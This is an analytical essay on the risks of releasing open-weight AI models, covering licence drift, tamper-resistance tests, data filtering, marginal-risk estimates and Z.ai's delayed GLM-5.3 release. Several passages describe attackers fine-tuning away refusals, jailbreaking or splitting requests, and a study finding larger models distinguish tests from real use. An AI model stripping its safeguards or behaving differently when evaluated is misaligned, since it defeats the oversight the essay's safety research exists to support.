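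Openness alone does not explain the loss. Xu and colleagues compared the models with Python packages, which list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Licence restrictions on the packages weakened over the first two steps and then roughly levelled off. The team also simulated remedies for Hugging Face. Rules that copied a parent model's conditions to its descendants did little without near-complete enforcement, because many model families have no stated conditions to copy. A rule that required every publisher to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, did better. When applied to three-quarters of the models with missing information, it moved the horizon from seven steps to about twenty on average, though individual runs varied widely.

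Other studies found the same drift. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes models whose licence barred commercial use but whose derivatives were released under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of software projects built on models with special machine-learning licences met the licences' obligations. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) therefore advises owners to back up a licence with contracts or restricted access. But Meta had restricted access to LLaMA, and the weights were still on 4chan within days.

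### What limits use when copying is free

A person who has a copy still needs a computer that can run it. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion weights. At two bytes each, they occupy 1.5 terabytes of memory, which would fill about nineteen specialised 80-gigabyte chips. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need seventy of these chips. Few individuals own that much hardware. Others could rent it from a cloud provider, but the provider might ask questions or refuse.

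Compression lowers this hardware barrier. Compressed to half a byte per weight, GLM-5.3 fits on five of the same chips and Kimi K3 on eighteen, not counting the extra memory needed to run them. According to noze, the compressed versions of GLM-5.3 put it within reach of a laboratory's hardware. Computing also gets cheaper, and newer small models can match older large ones, as Llama 3 8B did. Of the safeguard-free models and copies that 10a Labs counted, 41% had between three and eight billion weights, small enough to run on many laptops. For the largest models, hardware limits who can use a new ability at first, but more people can run them over the following years.

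People lose interest in a model when better ones appear. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is now several generations behind, and its downloads have fallen accordingly. But it can still do everything it could do in 2022, and people can fine-tune it to do more. Whether a model's age offers any protection depends on the danger. Programmers gradually patch the software flaws that an old model can find, but its guidance on making a pathogen would work just as well in ten years unless medicine or controls on materials had improved.

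### Casual users, determined users and r

Convenience has a strong effect on ordinary use. 10a Labs also counted 1,643 software projects that used or recommended models without safeguards. The number of new projects began to rise quickly in mid-2025, after a program called Ollama had made such models easy to install and several months before the number of available models surged. Making a model harder to get should therefore deter some people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removal from hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though motivated ones can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Some casual misusers will switch to another model, so the withdrawal won't prevent their misuse.

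The value of r depends on which of these groups does the harm. Suppose a withdrawal prevents 60% of the harm that casual misusers would do and 5% of the harm that determined ones would do. If casual misusers account for 70% of the harm from fake sexual images, the withdrawal alone gives r = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435. For a biological attack, casual misusers might account for only 5% of the harm, which gives r = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.08. Nobody has measured these percentages, and 60% seems high for a model as widely copied as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

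In the earlier worked example, publishing at once was the better choice only if r was above 0.6. Under these assumptions, withdrawal alone can't raise r that high, even if casual misusers do all the harm. It might be enough for an obscure model that few people have copied, or for one whose fault is discovered within hours. For a popular model that has been public for months, most of r has to come from measures that still work when people have the weights.

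## Testing a model as others could modify it

Withdrawing a model does little once it has spread, so a developer needs to find out before release what people could do with the weights. Testers can examine a closed model in the form customers will use, with its filters and trained refusals in place. But other people will compress an open-weight model, fine-tune it and merge it with other models within days of its release, and some of them will remove its safeguards. A test of only the original files will therefore probably miss the version that someone planning an attack would choose.

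Few people could modify a very large model themselves, because the work takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups, ranging from ordinary users who never work with the weights directly to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. But if one capable team removes the safeguards and publishes the modified model, every ordinary user can download it. So a developer who worries only about misuse by amateurs still has to test what professionals could make for those amateurs.

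Testers often look for dangerous abilities by asking a model for things it should refuse and trying different phrasings. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) warns that this method can miss the worst failures, some of which appear only when testers change the model's weights or internal signals. The experiments covered only variants of one small Llama model, but the warning is still hard to dispute for open-weight models because attackers can make the same changes.

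### From the shipped model to the worst plausible version

Testing starts with deciding which abilities would be dangerous, and in whose hands. Tse and colleagues advise concentrating on bottlenecks, the abilities that most directly determine whether an attack is possible. If would-be attackers mostly fail at laboratory work, a model that recites textbook biology adds little, while one that can diagnose a failed experiment might add a lot. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* asks developers to describe the assumed attacker before testing begins, including the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer who picks the attacker after seeing the results can usually find one weak enough for the model to pass. Medical researchers register trial plans in advance for a similar reason.

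The testers then run the model as released. This result matters because most users will never modify the model, and it also serves as a baseline. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for testing a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, the difference between the two results grows with model size. A large model can therefore have more hidden dangerous ability than a small one that refuses requests equally well.

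Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company assessed its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested their chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities. These abilities were comparable to those of open-weight models that people could already download. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

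Training a model to comply shows what it can already do. An attacker with time and money could also train it on dangerous subject matter, giving it abilities it did not have at release. Thinking Machines' account describes only versions trained to comply. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse, although OpenAI reported adopting only 9 of the 17 recommendations from METR (2025), an outside evaluator.

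Testers also need to give the modified versions tools, such as web search and code execution, because attackers will have them. A model that cannot answer a question from its weights alone may answer it easily once it can look up the right paper.

Finally, the developer has to allow for improvements that other people make. Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous at 70 points on some test. The version planned for release scores 20, a version without safeguards scores 50, and adding tools to the version without safeguards raises its score to 62. If outsiders could plausibly add another 10 points over the next two years, bringing the score to 72, the developer should treat the model as dangerous now, even though the planned release scores only 20. Tse and colleagues would allow unrestricted release only when the risk from likely modified versions is acceptable too.

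The size of that margin is mostly guesswork. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

### How long safeguards last

At each step of fine-tuning, the training program runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly, so the number of steps roughly measures an attacker's effort. People who design safeguards often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of safeguards, the best withstood several hundred steps. Standard safety training, and methods meant to make a model "unlearn" a subject, have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps.

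These figures use different units, and one step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But outsiders keep breaking defences that their designers thought were strong. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a training method as the first to hold up under the attacks it considered. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues recount in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that later studies found the method struggled against fine-tuning, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a safeguard can resist the attacks its designers thought of and still fail against a slightly different one.

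Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built a standard set of attacks, described in *TamperBench*, to make such results easier to compare. They got past the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight language models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can do this, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork may weaken the model's refusals. Refusals are still worth having because they stop careless users and some casual misusers. But anyone estimating p, the chance that the model proves dangerous, should assume that determined people have removed them.

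### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Because knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep it out during training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged any document containing at least two terms associated with dangerous biology. The stricter filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8 to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

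The team measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side.

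The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on dangerous biology, but apparently no worse elsewhere. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text had no effect on them, although it quickly undid a leading rival method.

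This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can last after release, but 10,000 steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because each attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Casper and colleagues point out that such attacks may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether collecting suitable training text would delay attackers for long.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous material supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding the rival safeguard prevented this, but all the defences failed when the team combined supplied passages with fine-tuning.

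How much this matters depends on the task. A model adds little by repeating a passage that an attacker could find and read, but it would add more if it could draw on fifty papers and plan the work. A model without background knowledge might search badly, as human non-experts do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

Caution is also warranted because the test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs, and because a model like GLM-5.3 has over a hundred times as many weights as the models in the study. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, although developers disclose so little about their filters that it is hard to tell why.

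Filtering seems to work for entire fields of science, but poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. Thinking Machines suggests that biology may be a good candidate partly because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents. The company concedes that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of these findings again. The prospects look worse in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, and a filter that removed those skills would ruin the model for ordinary security work.

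This unevenness is partly fortunate, because filtering looks most promising for biological dangers, where the share of harm that later measures can prevent (r) is likely to be lowest.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering virology out of a model makes it less useful to a vaccine researcher. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), mostly from the company AE Studio with two from Anthropic, tried to avoid this. They trained models to store sensitive knowledge in separate parts, called modules, that a developer can remove.

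Each layer of the model has a large shared part and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. On virology text, the training program turns on the virology module and always updates it, but only sometimes updates the shared part. Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module. On general text, the program updates the shared part and occasionally turns on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights, and offer vetted laboratories access to the complete model on the developer's servers.

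The researchers scored each version on a subject by the fraction of a normal model's training needed to predict text on that subject equally well. In a small trial with children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module they kept and 0.61 on one whose module they removed. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.99 and 0.65 on the same topics. In later trials with real text on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, the method used one training run instead of five and again came close to filtering, even as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

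For open weights, the important question is whether attackers could restore what the developer removed. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens from each missing subject and found that the knowledge came back much less readily than after unlearning. But O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect that a stronger attacker could recover part of the knowledge. Predicting text about virology is also different from helping in a laboratory. The method is worth trying on larger models, but regulators should not yet accept a missing module as proof that a model is safe.

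### How often developers report these tests

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models, all released in 2025 or popular that year. Only gpt-oss came with a report of tests on tampered versions of the model. None of the image and video generators they examined came with such a report, although modified image generators have already caused some of the clearest harm. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

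*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) sets out four criteria for evaluating open-weight models that account for their distinct risks. Of the 37 model families it reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none.

Thinking Machines has since published its account of Inkling. When Casper and colleagues looked at Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5, it mentioned no such tests. Z.AI later put its name to the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, which treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. According to the framework, security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions before its weights were released, but the framework's account of that release does not mention fine-tuning tests. Developers appear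 to have been slower to run these tests than to accept that they are needed.

Cost explains only part of the delay. Trying every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive, but a few serious attempts would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Competition is the larger problem, because a thorough test may give a developer a reason to postpone releasing its model, while a rival that does no testing can release on schedule.

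### Why a result can expire

A test shows what testers could get out of the weights at the time, but people later find better ways to use the same weights. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of extra training, or letting a model reason for longer, has raised some models well above their advertised performance. Better search tools, or software that lets a model work through a long task, could have a similar effect.

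Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.3 may have missed a dangerous ability. Two months after the weights came out, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report showing that the model could turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates. This does not prove that the tests failed, because Z.ai may have known about the ability beforehand. But anyone who first learned of it in October was too late to influence the decision to publish the weights.

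Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, training methods, tools or form of release. Once a model's weights are public, new tests mainly help defenders and anyone deciding about the next release.

Some test results may be wrong from the start because the model behaves differently when tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion weights and found that the larger ones were better at internally distinguishing a test from real use. A good result from a very large model is therefore less reassuring than the same result from a small one, though this finding alone does not mean the larger models concealed anything.

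### How much a pass should reassure

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That is true if "safe" means certainly safe. A pass can still lower p, by an amount that depends on how likely the testers were to catch a dangerous model. If q is that likelihood and the testers raise no false alarms, then:

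p after a pass = p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)

In the earlier worked example, p was 5%. Suppose testers try only the shipped version and would catch a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the model passes, p falls only to about 4.5%. If they also test modified versions with tools and would catch a dangerous model 50% of the time, a pass lowers p to about 2.6%. At a 90% detection rate, a pass lowers p to about 0.5%. These detection rates are invented, and no developer can yet measure its own with much confidence.

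The remaining risk determines whether the developer should hold the weights for another round of tests. Assume the earlier figures for the open model (r = 0.2, H = 1,000 and D = 10) and a 50% chance that the next round finds a danger the previous one missed. After the weak test, another round averts an expected 18 units of harm, well above the 10 units lost by holding the weights. After the test with a 50% detection rate, it averts 10.3 units, so the developer could reasonably publish or wait. After the 90% test, it averts about 2 units, so the developer should publish. Repeating the same tests would achieve almost nothing, because they would probably miss the same dangers.

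There is also an upper limit on q. If half of a model's danger comes from methods nobody has invented yet, even a perfect test of today's methods would reveal only half of it. Filtering can make the model itself less dangerous, even under some future attacks, whereas a test only improves the developer's estimate of the danger.

Inkling passed because Thinking Machines found that the modified versions were about as capable as models people could already download. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk, not that the modified versions were harmless. This conclusion concerns H, the harm the release would add, and depends on whether the company chose the right models for comparison.

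## Estimating what a release adds to existing risk

People who favour waiting for evidence usually accept that nobody can recall published weights. Their first reply is that this matters only in proportion to the harm a release adds. This added harm is usually called marginal risk, and it is measured against what people could already do with existing models and other tools. It is the H in the earlier condition, so the case for delay fails if it is close to zero.

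### Six steps for judging one threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful statement of this reply. The group of 25, which included people at Meta and Hugging Face, proposed six steps for assessing any one kind of misuse. The assessor first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The next two steps are to work out how much of the harm happens without open-weight models and what defences already exist. The assessor then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and lists the assumptions and uncertainties.

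One of the two threats that the group worked through is fake sexual images of real people. Their makers are mostly individuals or small online groups who target public figures or people they know. Before today's image generators, people made these images with Photoshop and later with a bot on the messaging app Telegram, which produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The main existing defence was to remove the images from the platforms where people shared them.

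Open-weight image generators added to existing risk because people could make versions that depict one particular person, and others with no skill could use them. Several incidents had already harmed real people by 2024, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable. They thought it hopeless to stop the spread of general image generators that run on a phone or laptop, but feasible to crack down on models tailored to real people. Civitai attempted such a crackdown a year later. The main uncertainty was how much misuse would move to anonymous or encrypted channels.

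The group reached the opposite conclusion about its other example, automated searching for software flaws. It rated the marginal risk as low because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new models too, and it knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models successfully. The rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but GLM-5.3's ability to attack Firefox makes them look less reliable now.

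Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis in six of them incomplete. They claimed only that these studies, on their own, did not demonstrate an increase in risk. Optimists often cite this as evidence that open-weight models add little risk, but one would expect the same result if few people had measured the increase properly. The group also warned that the six steps cover only known dangers and do not weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

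### What gpt-oss added

OpenAI carried out the most detailed public assessment of this kind before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release, so it gave "differential harm" more weight than in earlier releases. The term means the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology.

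The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

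OpenAI compared the gpt-oss results with those of three open-weight models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also compared them with its own closed model, o3. For biology it used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper estimate of what attackers could get from the public version by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create a known threat. The comparison with o3 was therefore also a rough check on gpt-oss's absolute level of danger.

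On the company's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. It generally beat the three other open-weight models, though often by little. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in written procedures. It clearly beat all three on a new test of troubleshooting, built from procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not online. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the modified model averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek with a browser.

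Training gpt-oss on hacking exercises improved its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to link many steps together, no model succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden inside a live system probably could not.

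OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and it published the weights. This conclusion is more credible because the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. The researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

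The study could not show how much harm (H) would follow, because nobody knows how much harm a four-point lead on a virology test represents. Most of its tests also used harmless questions in place of dangerous work, some results had margins of error several points wide, and the training data for the attacks was fairly small. The researchers considered only test scores, though they acknowledged that a model might also add risk by being easier to run or fine-tune.

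### How much models help novices

Trials with human participants come closer to H because they measure what people manage to do with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The group with AI models also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

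Laboratory work gave a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants had to work out the methods and materials for themselves. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, while the other half had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

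AI may still have helped participants in that trial. Only nine people finished, far too few to reveal a moderate effect. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of it grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit from mid-2025 models therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

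Models of about the same generation were very helpful with written tasks but much less so with laboratory work. Results from other trials also vary. One trial listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) found that one Anthropic model multiplied performance by 2.53 and a smaller one by 1.70, while an earlier trial of Anthropic's models found no significant benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies measure different things. It also expects organised groups to make better use of information than lone novices, because they can pool skills and equipment. A small effect on undergraduates may be a poor guide to the effect on a group that already includes a competent virologist.

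These trials used closed models. They are still relevant because open-weight models tend to catch up, but they do not measure what any particular open release adds. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this for Beam, an American open-weight model. Ten people with no science background used Beam for five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and ten others used Kimi K3. An expert gave the plans an average score of 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but seventeen of the twenty participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user accounted for about 85% of that group's points.

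Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it compared the two models only with each other and had no group working without AI. The task was also very hard, so a participant could get a good deal of help from a model, still fall short of a workable plan, and score zero. Beam's lower average may also partly reflect its refusals, which attackers can remove. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%.

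### Added to what?

An estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a type of attack would cause 100 units of harm a year without AI. Existing open-weight models raise this to 130, and misuse of closed models raises it to 140. A new open-weight model would bring the total to 150. The release then adds 50 units compared with no AI, 20 compared with earlier open-weight models alone, and 10 compared with everything attackers can already use.

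For a developer deciding about one release, the right figure is 10, because the other 40 units will occur whatever it decides. A legislature deciding how to treat AI as a whole has more reason to care about the total of 50. People make a mistake when they use the 10 to answer the legislature's question and report that AI poses little danger because the latest model is much like the one before.

Closed models are the hardest part of the baseline to estimate. A week after Kimi K3 came out, a column in Semafor argued that it did not threaten national security because it was no better than what the leading laboratories offered. This follows only if attackers can get the same help from closed models. In mid-2025 they often could. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But closed developers can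 keep improving their safeguards, as Anthropic did with the classifier it added to Fable 5. As they succeed, attackers get less from closed models, and an open-weight model of the same ability adds more to the risk. An assessor should therefore compare what attackers can get from a modified open model with what they actually extract from closed models, which is usually less than those models would provide without refusals.

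Tse and colleagues would base the scrutiny of a release on how capable the model is relative to the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This is a sensible way to spend limited effort while the best closed models are fairly harmless. Once they are dangerous, an open-weight model could be well behind them and still be dangerous, so the level of scrutiny cannot depend on that comparison alone.

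### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers often extend the argument to models that do not exist yet. They say that if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, withholding their own only sends users to the rival. The market makes this plausible. On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a large model that it said could run on a desktop computer (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Reflection AI published Beam's weights the next day. Marshall (2026) pointed out in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that neither model matched the best Chinese open-weight models on a common test of computer work. An attacker who wanted that ability could therefore already get a better model.

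Two models that are equal on one test can still differ on another. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored highest of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI compared, though only by a fraction of a point. The company also reports that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. This benefits customers, but it also makes misuse cheaper, which a comparison of scores would not show. Models therefore need to be compared on the specific threat, at a price the attacker can pay.

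The chance that a rival will publish a similar model also matters. In the earlier worked example, holding back the open model averts an expected 20 units of harm and causes a loss of 10. If there is a 50% chance that a rival immediately publishes a perfect substitute, the expected harm averted falls to 10. The expected loss to users also halves, to 5, because they can turn to the rival's model if it is published. The decision therefore matters less to the public, but holding back is still worthwhile. The developer may also lose customers to the rival, which is a real cost to the company but a poor reason for the public to accept a dangerous release.

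Even if a rival is certain to release a similar model later, waiting has some benefit because defenders gain the time in between. The belief that rivals will release anyway can also be self-fulfilling. Five developers might each publish because they expect the other four to, although all five would hold back if they could trust one another. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports an expectation that competition from Chinese developers and smaller American laboratories will push the leading companies to open more capable models. Competition does not always have this effect, however. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model than the one it opened in October, closed for security and performance reasons.

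A developer that relies on this argument should therefore be able to name the rival model, show that it is equally useful for the same threat, and say when it will be released. The argument is strong if the rival model is already out, but it justifies very little if the developer only expects that someone will eventually release one.

### When small additions accumulate

Even a correct estimate of marginal risk can mislead when many developers release models. If ten releases each raise the risk 3% above the level left by the previous one, total risk rises by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), yet each developer can truthfully report that its own model made little difference. Tse and colleagues warn of this compounding, as did OpenAI's researchers in the gpt-oss study, who recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk.

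Developers are already judging new open-weight models against models that were themselves judged against earlier ones. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. A year later, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with the open-weight models then available. Reflection AI then compared Beam with twelve models, including gpt-oss and Inkling, and rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in all four categories it assessed, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. On the pathogen test, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Such tests do not measure laboratory skill. But developers who looked only at differences between models would reach the same reassuring conclusion whether all the models scored 20% or 90%.

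Assessors cannot distinguish a 3% increase in risk from no increase when their margins of error are several points wide, so a steady series of small increases will look like no increase at all. Risk does not accumulate, though, if each release truly adds nothing, and defences may improve in the meantime.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses the usual remedy, a fixed limit on the total risk that society will tolerate, however little each release adds. Suppose the limit is 30% above today's level and each release raises the existing risk by 3%. Eight releases would stay within the limit, but a ninth would bring the total increase to 30.5%. The ninth developer would complain, with some justification, that its model was no worse than the other eight. Because nobody can recall those eight, a regulator could not withdraw one to make room, as it could with closed models.

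At present, developers mostly set such limits for themselves, and some of the limits depend on which models are already available. Reflection AI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity only if it contributes decisively to a severe attack, or to a broader advantage for attackers, that would not have been possible with existing open models or with frontier models that lack robust safeguards. Under that definition, once one developer has released an open model that can shut down a power grid, the next equally capable model cannot be rated Critical for that ability.

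Governments have more authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, but a national limit does not bind developers abroad, whose models people can download just as easily. An international body could in principle set a limit for all developers. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has said that shared thresholds are urgently needed, but Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet set out any specifically for open-weight models. They would also let the limit depend on how well a society can absorb harm at the time of release. This is reasonable, but someone would have to keep measuring that capacity as well.

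## Holding the weights back while evidence is gathered

A developer who has tested a model and compared it with its rivals may still not know what people will do with it. The developer can learn more by offering the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer can still patch the model or switch it off. Users also lose less than if they had no access to the model, which reduces D, the loss caused by delay.

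What a developer learns while holding the weights back depends partly on who gets access to the model, since security specialists will find different things from ordinary customers. The developer also has to log enough of what users do to notice misuse. It should decide beforehand which findings would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. Otherwise, holding the weights back may only delay the release.

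The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. Larger ones followed in May and August. OpenAI released the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own replica of it. OpenAI staged the release by size, so every stage was irreversible. Developers now more often stage a release by access, offering the same model to a few partners, then to paying customers, and finally to everyone as a download.

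### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

On Friday 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The reason was the model's hacking ability, and Z.ai wrote in its model card that this had developed "faster than we expected". That can only have been partly surprising, since Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But the model had also become much better at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known bugs in a browser component into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

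While Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, customers could pay to use the model through the company's own service. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the company reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

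With the announcement, Z.ai opened a public register of 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. It rated 1,097 of them critical or high. When noze read the register on 18 August, 53 of the flaws were public and 2,383 were still under embargo. The Chinese security firm Clouditera had submitted 56% of the findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities another 22%.

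The register already listed more than 2,400 of these flaws on the day the delay began, although they are sometimes presented as a result of it. Axios also attributes them to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so an unknown share came from older models. The flaws are good evidence that the models help defenders, but they don't show much about what anybody learned during the two weeks.

The length of the window is slightly uncertain. noze, which consulted Hugging Face on 2 September, dates the weights to 25 August, three days earlier than promised. But the same article describes outsiders producing compressed versions "in three days", which would fit a date closer to the end of the month, and Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face gives no date. 25 August is still the best-supported date, which makes the window eleven days long. Z.ai seems to have been less cautious with the smaller Flash version. According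 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published Flash's weights before the main model's, after a trial in which people used Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who had made it.

### Could anything have stopped the release?

Z.ai said in its announcement, "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch", and named no finding that would change the plan. The model card released with the weights gives benchmark scores and describes in detail how Z.ai measured them, but it contains no results from safety tests. The security partners may have found nothing alarming, and Z.ai might have extended the delay if they had, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have published the weights regardless of the findings.

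The safeguards that Z.ai added in those two weeks to make the model reject malicious requests were also bound to be short-lived. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

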